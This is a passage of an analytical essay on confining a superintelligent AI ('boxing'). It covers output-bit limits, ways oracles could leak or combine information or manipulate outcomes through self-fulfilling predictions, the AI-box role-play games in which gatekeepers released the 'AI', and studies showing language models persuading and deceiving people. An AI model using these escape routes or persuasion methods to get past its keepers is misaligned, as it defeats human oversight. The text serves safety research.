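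The figure of 3,000 bits comes from work on how predictable English is. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked people to guess a passage one letter at a time. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry about 4.76 bits. But readers can guess most letters from what came before, and a letter they can predict carries little information. One of Shannon's subjects got 89 out of 129 right at the first attempt. Shannon concluded that English carries something like one bit per letter. His average word had 4.5 letters, so 500 words with spaces and punctuation come to roughly 3,000 characters, or about 3,000 bits.

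Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996) reports that Shannon's method gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Researchers can now use language models to run his guessing game on much longer passages. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek's *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found values within his range when the models were given the previous 100 characters, and the values kept falling slowly as that context grew to about 10,000 characters. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) puts GPT-5's long prose at 0.74 bits per character, close to its figure of 0.77 for human prose. These estimates don't make it feasible to vet every message, because even at 0.6 bits per character, a 500-word text has about 10⁵⁴² possible forms.

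These estimates assume that the AI writes something like ordinary English, but it does not have to. If the channel accepts any string of letters and spaces, 3,000 characters can carry more than 14,000 bits. Keepers should use this higher figure when working out how much information could leave the box. A limit on the number of bits also covers anything hidden inside an innocent-looking answer, however the AI encodes it, provided the keepers have closed the covert channels.

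The limit on output has to apply to everything the keepers receive, because short answers can be combined into a longer one. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes keepers who are confident that no five-bit message is dangerous but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each half is then one of only 32 messages they consider safe, but people will read the halves together, and some of the 1,024 possible pairs could be dangerous even if every five-bit message is safe by itself.

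Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check each partial answer before asking for the next. The same issue arises with a single AI that answers many questions, since 3,000 yes-or-no answers can carry as much information as a 500-word text. Lampson required confined programs to keep no memory between calls, which would make it harder, but not impossible, for an AI to spread a message over many answers. The two oracles in the example do not need a shared memory to produce a dangerous pair of answers.

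### What one message can do

Restricting an AI's output to a few bits limits how many different messages it can send, but not the consequences of someone acting on one. A single bit can decide whether a government goes to war, because the danger of a "yes" depends on the question it answers.

Keepers have to vet each answer the AI could give together with the action that would follow it. The most harm the AI can do with one message is the harm from whichever allowed answer would do the most damage if it were wrong. If the keepers allow only two answers, or even a thousand, they can estimate this harm for each one and refuse to ask the question if any estimate is too high. They can therefore plan for the AI to lie, which they could not do with free text. This protection depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and people may fail to foresee what a wrong answer would lead to.

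An answer can also change the world without being false. Armstrong and O'Rourke set up a simple simulation in which investors and customers respond to an oracle's published predictions. A company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, it makes 7.8.

An oracle that wanted its published prediction to be accurate would do better to predict 10.5. The company would then make exactly that (4.2 plus 6.3), and the prediction would have raised its profit by 75%. The oracle would have done this by outputting a single number, without lying or persuading anyone to break a rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely, and recommend questions whose correct answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Keepers would have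 to recognise such questions in advance, which is easier when the question is about a star's mass than when it is about a share price.

### Reading an answer, running it and building it

In 1998, Brown asked Atkins whether the owners of a boxed superintelligence would follow its advice, run its programs or build its machines. Advice affects the world only through the decisions of the person who reads it. That person may be manipulated, but can also hesitate, ask a colleague or do nothing.

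If somebody runs a program the AI wrote on another computer, the program has whatever permissions that computer gives it, and the sandbox has no control over it. A machine built from the AI's design likewise does whatever its structure makes it do, whether or not the builders understood the design. If they could not work out what the design was for, the AI would not need to deceive them in conversation.

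Lampson had a rule that a customer who confines a program must also confine any untrusted program it calls. Keepers could follow this rule by running the AI's program in its own sandbox. That is a sensible precaution, but it only moves the opening, because the second program is useful only if something comes out of it. At some point a person has to read a result, or a machine outside every sandbox has to act on one.

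Keepers could instead ask for a proof, like the one for seL4, that the program is correct before running it. But they would first have to state exactly what the program should do, which they cannot do for many of the things they would want from a superintelligence.

The line between reading and running is blurred, because other programs must process text to display it on a screen. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* lists some open problems that result, such as which programs are secure enough for viewing a boxed AI's logs and when people can safely copy and paste its output. Keepers could avoid most of these problems by printing plain characters on paper, though this would be less convenient.

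People increasingly want AI agents, meaning AIs that carry out tasks by themselves. In September, Schneier (2026) warned in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an ordinary virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, will not hold a capable agent. His warning concerns flawed boxes, but a comment from a reader named Jimmy would apply even to a flawless one. Jimmy wrote that once an agent needs passwords, network access or fresh data to do real work, the walls "start leaking by design". He added that what an agent chooses to send out is much harder to inspect afterwards than the code it runs.

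### Questions that need only a few bits

A defender of boxing can object that some valuable questions have very short answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a funder who asks an oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. Ten bits are enough to pick one project out of 1,024, and a good choice could save years of work. The funder could judge the answer by also funding a project chosen at random and comparing the two.

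This is a good objection to Brown's claim that anything coming out of the vault would be a trap. The oracle cannot give the funder a new idea, because people wrote every project on the list. If it gives a bad answer, the funder supports a project already under consideration. A list could still contain a project more dangerous than anyone realises, and a hostile oracle might choose it for that reason. But the funder might have chosen the same project without any AI, and experts can examine a list of 1,024 projects before the funder asks the oracle.

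The objection does not refute premise 2, since ten bits are still output. It also applies only to questions whose right answer people have already thought of and listed. An oracle limited to choosing a treatment from a list cannot describe one that no doctor has imagined. Much of what people hope to get from a superintelligence is something no one has thought of yet, such as new proofs, programs and designs, which often take thousands of bits to write down.

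People could try to get a long answer by asking a series of short questions. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility in a million. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the best questions break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time. The method suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For instance, finding two large prime numbers from their product is very difficult, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes a moment. A strategy for ending a war has no similar test, and people could tell whether a step was right only after acting on it.

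Developers would also have a strong incentive to widen the channel. The same survey of research questions lists "uptake" among the properties a container should have, meaning that AI builders should want to use it, and adds that it should allow all the experiments they could run without one. A very narrow channel fails this requirement. If a superintelligence were allowed one ten-bit answer a day, its keepers would wait 300 days for the information in 500 words of ordinary English. A rival with a text window could read those words in a few minutes. Atkins's imaginary corporation built its AI to beat competitors, so it would find that difference hard to accept.

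## People as part of the security boundary

If a developer lets a boxed AI communicate with a person through a text window, that person becomes part of the security boundary, the line that an untrusted program must not be able to act across. The sandbox may still stop every action its policy forbids, but if the person can also plug in a network cable, the AI stays contained only while that person follows the rules. The trusted base of seL4 was a short list of hardware and code. With a gatekeeper, the list also includes a person, whose behavior no proof covers.

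### What a security hole in a person would be

In software, a security hole is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its rules forbid. A person has a similar hole if someone else can predictably get them to break the rules they are there to enforce. For example, a prison guard might unlock the door for anyone in a doctor's coat. A guard who forgets to lock the door one night in a hundred is unreliable, but a prisoner who doesn't know which night is unlikely to be able to exploit the mistake.

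Sometimes the rules themselves are at fault. In July 2002 Yudkowsky described a common proposal to keep an AI boxed "until it convinces us that it's Friendly", meaning safe and well disposed towards humanity. As with Hanson's plan, if the AI deceived the gatekeeper, he would be following the procedure when he opened the box, so a more conscientious gatekeeper would not help.

Much of what engineers know about software flaws also applies to people. Most people share certain errors of judgement, so an attacker can study those errors in advance on somebody else. One of these errors affects boxing directly. The people Yudkowsky was arguing with said they could not imagine anything an AI might say that would change their minds, and concluded that no such argument existed. But one person's failure to think of an argument is weak evidence about whether a much more capable mind could find one.

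Human flaws are also harder to fix than software flaws. A browser maker can get a fix to users within days, but there is no equivalent update for human judgement. Training reaches people one at a time, wears off, and works best against tricks the trainers already know, whereas Yudkowsky's worry in 1998 was about unfamiliar ones.

A gatekeeper also has to succeed every time. Suppose the AI makes one request a day and the gatekeeper refuses 999 out of every 1,000. The chance of refusing every request for a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%, which leaves a 31% chance that the box is opened. This calculation assumes that the requests are independent. A real gatekeeper might grow warier after seeing through a few attempts, or get tired.

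People also differ from software in other ways, most of which help the defender. Every copy of a program has the same flaws, so an attack that works on one copy works on all of them, whereas people differ from one another. In 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he kept his methods of persuasion secret because he didn't want "anyone else to know the human root password". A root password gives full control of a computer. The remark was presumably a joke, but it implies that one method would work on everybody. His later record of wins and losses suggests that no such method exists, or that he didn't have it.

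Attackers can also get their own copy of a program and test attacks on it in private until one works. They cannot do this with a particular gatekeeper, who sees each attempt and may report it. A program also has to process whatever its interface accepts, while a person can stop reading, leave the room or ask a colleague. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a losing player's account of one role-play, expected to answer much of what a real AI said by thinking about it overnight and consulting other smart people. These defences work only if the job allows them, and someone whose job is to read the AI's answers cannot refuse to read them for long.

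### A gatekeeper who wanted to open the box

In his message of 13 December 1999, Yudkowsky imagined himself as the gatekeeper of an AI confined to an isolated Java program with a text terminal. The AI was only mildly superhuman, with sixteen times a human's processing power and four times his own intelligence. He thought this setup was unrealistic because the first such AI would more likely run on a supercomputer or across many machines.

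He wrote that he knew enough cognitive science to notice anything peculiar happening to his mind and smash the machine before the change was complete. He thought it might be a fair fight if he started out absolutely determined, though he expected to lose eventually if he kept talking. He gave himself no chance against a full superintelligence. The numbers make these forecasts look more precise than they are. In a reply the same day, Ross Finlayson (1999) asked what being ten or twenty times smarter than a human would even mean. Finlayson suggested applying access controls to an AI as one would to any person, so that it could not enter sensitive areas even if it had argued its way out of the box.

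Yudkowsky then wrote that in real life he would let the AI out immediately "because I'm its friend", and that this was "the correct thing to do". He expected that anyone self-aware enough to put up a fight would reach the same view.

At the time he believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, his later essay on the mistake, reconstructs the argument. Nobody knows whether life has any meaning. Let *q* be the probability that it has, and let *V(a)* be the value of an action *a* in that case. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero, so the expected value of *a* is

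*q × V(a) + (1 − q) × 0 = q × V(a)*

The possibility that life is meaningless doesn't affect the decision, so a rational person acts as if life had meaning. Since humans still disagreed about what that meaning was, they should build a superintelligence to find out. If it wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or there was no right thing to do.

The algebra is sound, but he assumed without noticing that a mind that discovered what was right would have to do it. *That Tiny Note of Discord* traces this error to treating "right" as if it meant an argument that would compel any mind. An AI could work out exactly what people mean by "right" and have no inclination to act on it.

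By December 2004 Yudkowsky was saying he had been wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. In the harsher *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he concludes that the AI design he favoured in 1997 would have wiped out the human species for nothing, turning everything it could reach into generic tools, such as stored energy with no use and computers with no programs to run.

This change of mind is better evidence about gatekeepers than his forecast that he would lose. He had thought harder about manipulation than most people, yet he would have opened the box before the AI typed anything. Willpower and training would not have stopped him, because he would have been acting on a considered but false belief. However, his case is poor evidence of how hard a gatekeeper is to persuade, since he already wanted to do what the AI would have asked.

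### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing part of his claim on volunteers. On 6 July he announced two role-plays over private text chat, in which he played the AI. In both, the volunteer playing the gatekeeper expected to refuse to let the AI out but ended up releasing it.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) summarises the rules. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for two hours. The AI player may lie, but may not offer bribes or make threats outside the game. Tricking the gatekeeper into releasing the AI doesn't count, because the release has to be knowing and voluntary. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including being irrational or breaking character. When a list member objected that the AI player could cheat, Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and must personally announce the release.

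A gatekeeper can therefore win by typing "no" for two hours, and many people have found it hard to believe that anyone loses. Other players took up the game to find out. Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3* describes two games against the highest bidders among a crowd of challengers, and Datawitch describes one against a housemate called Ra. The table lists eight games.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
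|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | Not released |
| Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | Not released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won | Not released |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won | Not released |
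| Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |

Yudkowsky stopped after the two losses. Justin Corwin played far more games. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore count 26, with no time limit, and report that both men won many times, but not every time. Tuxedage's post ends with a personal record of three wins and three losses but mentions only four games elsewhere, so the final tally probably includes later games.

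The players wrote down their predictions for the two games Tuxedage lost. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning and the anonymous gatekeeper gave less than 1%, while Tuxedage was 90% and 85% confident of winning. The gatekeepers were right about the results, yet both came away less sure of themselves. Alexei said he had come close to losing a couple of times, and he believed he would have lost without a rule change that let him, instead of the AI player, decide the facts of the imagined world. He wrote that checking whether he could think of an argument that would persuade him had been "a terrible method" of estimating how persuadable he was.

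After their games, Alexei estimated Tuxedage's chance of winning against an average person at 80%, and the anonymous gatekeeper estimated it at 90%. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because each gatekeeper had seen only one game and had paid $300 for it. Tuxedage wondered whether they were impressed partly because they had paid.

### What the games can show

A single honest loss in these games is enough to show that a person firmly resolved to keep the AI in the box may still release it, and Datawitch's game is a clear example. Datawitch had told Ra that losing was impossible and intended to win, but released the AI after about four hours. Datawitch also had little reason to fake a defeat, having made no public prediction and won no money by losing.

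Outsiders still have to rely on the players' accounts because the winners have not published their transcripts. Yudkowsky said he didn't want readers to look at a transcript and decide that they would not have been convinced. He said that the longer they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, the harder it would be for them to conclude that it couldn't happen to them. Datawitch's reason is more personal: the conversation contained things neither player would want online, and it would have gone differently if they had expected an audience.

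Both reasons are understandable, but without a transcript nobody can tell whether the AI player found a weakness that a real AI could use or relied on something peculiar to the game. One commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that a gatekeeper might have agreed to report a loss to make people take AI risk more seriously. Another proposed a compromise in which a trusted third party reads the log and publishes only a few bits of information, such as whether a real-world bribe decided the game. Alexei did something similar for Tuxedage's anonymous opponent, confirming from the logs that the game had followed the rules.

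The table shows four releases in eight games, but those games are not a random sample, so they can't establish how often gatekeepers release the AI. A commenter who had won as gatekeeper without reporting it wondered how many others had done the same, and another recalled winning "with ease" in about 2015. Wins by the AI player are more likely to be reported because they usually make better stories than a gatekeeper saying "no" for two hours. Some confident gatekeepers have offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that they would hold out. An AI player who expected to win more than one in eleven such games would make money on average by accepting.

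The volunteers were also unusual. Most came from a small circle with a strong interest in AI, and the gatekeepers usually played because they doubted they could lose. This could bias the results in either direction, since overconfident people may prepare badly, while stubborn ones may be good at refusing. The objection applies less to Corwin's games, because he approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's came to him. A laboratory's gatekeepers would also be a selected group, perhaps a similar one. One commenter thought that employees of the leading AI companies, who read a model's output before approving its release, are overconfident about their resistance to persuasion.

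The gatekeeper's motive is the hardest thing to copy in a game. Hal Finney (2002), replying on the list to Yudkowsky's announcement, found the results fascinating but asked how committed the gatekeepers really were and what they imagined would happen if they gave in. He suggested letting other people question each gatekeeper in public beforehand so that readers could judge their commitment. Yudkowsky's later games make the question more pressing. The only gatekeeper who released him in a high-stakes game had set out to be indifferent to the money and wanted to see his methods at work. Both games that Yudkowsky lost had thousands of dollars at stake.

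A real gatekeeper would risk far more than a lost bet, but would also have a reason to open the box that no player in Yudkowsky's games has, because a real superintelligence might bring enormous benefits if it were safe. A real AI would not have to stop after two hours, and it could get out without the gatekeeper's knowing consent. The rules of the game also forbid the gatekeeper to leave, wait until morning or ask for advice, all of which a sensible laboratory would encourage. Some of these differences make release more likely in reality than in the game, others make it less likely, and nobody knows their net effect. We can therefore learn little about a real AI from the games, and controlled studies provide better evidence on persuasion.

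### Prisons and automatic guards

Many clever prisoners would like to talk their way out, and prison staff are not always cleverer than they are. One commenter on Datawitch's post said that prisoners and guards play this game a million times a day and that the prisoners almost always lose. Another, who works in a hospital system, remembered two alerts about prisoners whom the prison had to let out for treatment and who got away from their escorts while receiving it.

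Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on the forum of a science-fiction role-playing game, contains a good account of why prisons work. The contributor Arenamontanus pointed out that a jail is a system, not an individual decision-maker. It can punish disloyal guards and check their decisions, so it can be strong even if the people in it are individually weak. Byzantine Laser added that a prisoner who wins over a guard on the cell block still has to pass the guard at the front door, who has less interest in helping. Knowing this also makes the first guard less likely to try.

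This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about institutions from games with one gatekeeper. But people have had centuries to improve prisons by learning from escapes, and society survives each escape because the police can usually catch the prisoner. The first box for a superintelligence would have no such history, and its first failure might be impossible to reverse. Guards and prisoners also have roughly the same range of abilities, so prisons offer no evidence about whether a system of people could contain something far outside that range. Arenamontanus conceded that we would never know whether our precautions were excessive, prudent or a waste of effort.

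A prison also doesn't need its inmates' advice, whereas the owners of a boxed AI want to use its answers. Another contributor to the thread proposed giving the person who talks with the AI no power to release it, just as prison psychologists don't carry keys to the cells. Arenamontanus agreed but noted, as Brown had in 1998, that people might still follow the AI's advice or run its programs.

Some critics object to having a human guard at all. Programmers normally test software with a test harness, a program that runs the software on prepared inputs and checks the results automatically. A harness has no sympathy or boredom for the AI to exploit. For a problem such as factoring, it can accept or reject the AI's answer without showing anyone any text.

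Where the results are this easy to check, the objection succeeds, and that part of the boundary no longer includes a person. But a harness enforces only the tests that somebody wrote, and many questions have no such test. People also still have to decide what to test, what the AI may do after passing, and when to change the rules. A developer could replace the human guard with another AI, but would then need grounds to trust it. If the developer has grounds to trust only a weaker AI, that AI may be easier to fool than a person.

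### Requiring several gatekeepers

If one person is too weak a safeguard, a laboratory can require several people to agree before anyone releases the AI. Whether this helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose three gatekeepers decide independently and each has the same chance of agreeing to a dangerous release.

| Chance that each gatekeeper agrees | Chance of release if all three must agree | Chance of release if any one can open the box |
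|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

Adding gatekeepers makes the box weaker if any one of them can release the AI, because it can work on whoever is easiest to persuade. Requiring them all to agree makes the box much stronger against an AI that usually fails to persuade a gatekeeper, but not against one that nearly always succeeds. How much unanimity helps depends on premise 4, the claim that a superintelligence could find and use people's weaknesses. The games cannot settle how likely a superintelligence would be to persuade each gatekeeper. Arenamontanus suggested extending the games to see whether an AI player could persuade a group to release it.

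In 2002 Yudkowsky called arguments for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, "moot" if one could show that the humans cannot keep the AI in. That was too quick, because his games gave one person the power to release the AI. One gatekeeper's failure does not show that a laboratory where nobody holds that power alone would also fail, so the laboratory design needs its own assessment.

The figures in the table are too optimistic if the gatekeepers don't decide independently. They may make the same errors of judgement, or read the same message and find it convincing for the same reason. As a partial remedy, Byzantine Laser proposed giving control of the computers and their outside links to people who have little or no contact with the AI, so that it cannot influence them directly. But they have to learn about the AI from somebody, most obviously the colleagues who talk with it every day.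 One of those colleagues may, like Yudkowsky in 1999, sincerely believe that releasing it is right.

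## How well AI systems persuade and deceive people

Researchers can measure how well existing AI systems change people's minds, though nobody can measure how likely a superintelligence would be to win over a gatekeeper. Since 2024, they have run experiments on more than 100,000 people. These experiments test the human half of premise 3, the claim that people have weaknesses someone could exploit.

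In most of these experiments, volunteers rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, hold a text conversation with an AI instructed to change their view, and then rate the statement again. A randomly chosen comparison group talks about something neutral or has no conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final averages, in points. An effect of ten points might mean that everyone moved by ten, or that a few people changed their minds completely while most did not move.

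### From matching people to beating them

In early studies, AI persuaded people about as well as humans did. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had volunteers hold short debates with either another person or GPT-4, then a leading model. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 82% higher than in debates between two people. Without those details, GPT-4's advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled the early studies and attributed much of the variation in their results to differences in their settings.

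*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations of about nine minutes had an average effect of 9.4 points on participants' views. The estimated effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

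Personal details added less than half a point on average, far less than the large benefit Salvi and colleagues had found. Conversation mattered more, as talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. This suggests that chatting with an AI is riskier for a gatekeeper than reading a single printed answer.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

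*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert persuaders, a harder test than comparing it with average volunteers. The study used 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The study also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

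| Human persuaders | Average effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for the coaching, where they studied the AI that had beaten them. They could question it and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Even so, no individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's.

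The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, so it could put many more factual claims into each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Keepers could therefore make an AI less persuasive by shortening and slowing its messages, but in this experiment the limited AI still matched some of the best human persuaders available.

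After five to ten months, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading helps a gatekeeper only if the rules require a delay before opening the box, because a persuaded gatekeeper could otherwise open it within minutes.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in experiments on 19,145 people. On one issue, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, and a video ad featuring a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The video lasted at most a minute, so part of the difference may reflect how long people spent on the subject.

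### Deception

Most of these studies concern political questions on which people can reasonably disagree. A gatekeeper has to withstand both persuasion and manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them.

To test deception, researchers need questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question.

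People working alone got 70% of the quiz questions right. That fell to 62% when human persuaders argued for wrong answers, and to 55% when Claude did. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. Claude was also more persuasive when arguing for right answers, raising the score to 82%, compared with 78% for human persuaders.

Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders in how often people followed its advice, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had remained confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation.

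This is encouraging if an AI's keepers can check some of its answers. But the quiz forced Claude to lie on about half the questions, including ones where people were likely to notice. An AI that chose when to lie could answer truthfully for months and lie only when nobody could check.

People may not notice when an AI is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued either for or against the theory, and could substantially raise or lower people's belief in it. People who heard arguments for the theory rated the AI as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than did people who heard arguments against it.

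Telling the AI to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards depend on the AI following instructions, which people containing an AI they distrust cannot assume it will do. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether the listener suspected lying.

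In a cruder test, using fraudulent email, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported that 54% of recipients clicked a link in messages that an AI had written without human help (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*).

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade or mislead, so the results are evidence about what an AI can do. Premise 5 is about whether an AI would have reason to do it, and needs other evidence, such as a UK test in which a model put pressure on a software maintainer.

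### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

A gatekeeper has to act to release an AI, and people's actions often don't match their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with an AI, averaging seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

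The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight approaches to getting people to sign. Opinions moved most among people who did not already support the cause, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. A laboratory should therefore worry about its staff's existing sympathies as well as how well they argue. Yudkowsky in 1999 is an extreme example of a sympathetic gatekeeper, because he was already convinced that releasing the AI was right and an AI would only have needed to get him to act.

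In one part of the contest with the canvassers, each volunteer received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Signing a petition or giving away a pound is a small sacrifice and breaks no rule. None of these experiments asked a trained and warned person to break a rule they had strong reasons to keep. The AI-box role-plays come closer to that situation but are much weaker evidence.

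Points on an opinion scale do not measure the chance that a gatekeeper will release an AI. Suppose a gatekeeper rates the statement "I should let the AI out" at 2 out of 100, and a conversation with the AI raises the rating to 15. That shift is as large as those in the best experiments, but the gatekeeper still refuses to release the AI.

The averages also don't show how easily some people were influenced, and those people matter most to an attacker. In the debaters' experiments, 48% of those who opposed a policy before talking with the AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In the quiz, some people followed Claude's advice one time in ten and others followed it every time.

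### Hints slipped into ordinary answers

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the same models. The participants in those studies were paid and had agreed to the conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion without a captive audience. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's opinion of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in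 which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Users of the quietly arguing chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it.

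Four in ten users never encountered the argument because the subject did not come up. That part of the explanation does not apply to a boxed AI, because a gatekeeper's job is to read whatever the AI writes. But even among users who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This is encouraging for oracle designs, because an AI that may discuss only chemistry has to fit any persuasion into answers about chemistry, and brief asides of that kind did little in this experiment. However, the researchers had told their chatbot to be restrained, and a more capable AI might make better use of the same opportunities.

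### Warnings, experience and second opinions

Warning people about AI persuasion reduces its effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American volunteers a short notice before a conversation with an AI. It explained that people can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that the AI may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in opinion by 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take gave no clear extra protection. A competent laboratory would warn its gatekeepers, so studies that gave no warning probably overstate the risk, but about half the effect remained even with the warning.

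Knowing that the other party is an AI offers little protection by itself against being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some volunteers believed they were talking with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more open to its view. Many thought an AI's opinions were fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change them. A laboratory could require gatekeepers to write down their objections to whatever the AI proposes, though the experiments did not test this.

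There is less evidence on whether training helps people resist persuasion. The debaters' coaching taught them to persuade, so it does not show whether similar practice would help anyone resist. The quiz takers who grew wary of Claude after seeing through a false argument are a more relevant example. Their experience suggests that a gatekeeper should practise on an AI known to lie.

Evidence on second reviewers is indirect too. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the rise in conspiracy belief, so a reviewer who knows the facts can undo some of the damage. But people would often consult a superintelligence because nobody knew the facts. The quiz takers, however, faced the persuader alone, and Liu and colleagues forbade them to search the web or use other AI tools. Someone free to check claims and ask for advice should be harder to mislead.

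### Whether more capable models are more persuasive

Across the models in the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the computing used to build a model went with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. At that rate, gaining another ten points would take roughly two million times as much computing. If persuasiveness instead rose steeply with general ability, even modest effects today would be a warning about superintelligence.

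Training made a larger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. A small model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o when the researchers used a second model to choose the most persuasive of its possible replies. A developer could therefore make an AI much more persuasive, deliberately or by accident, without making it more intelligent in other respects.

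Comparisons between companies' models suggest the same thing. Chen and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most persuasive of four models released in 2025 and Grok 4 the least, although Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as an earlier leading model on a difficult test of expert knowledge. They still conclude that recent advances have made AI more persuasive, because a similar experiment with an older model found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertisements. Developers have since released more capable models than any in these studies.

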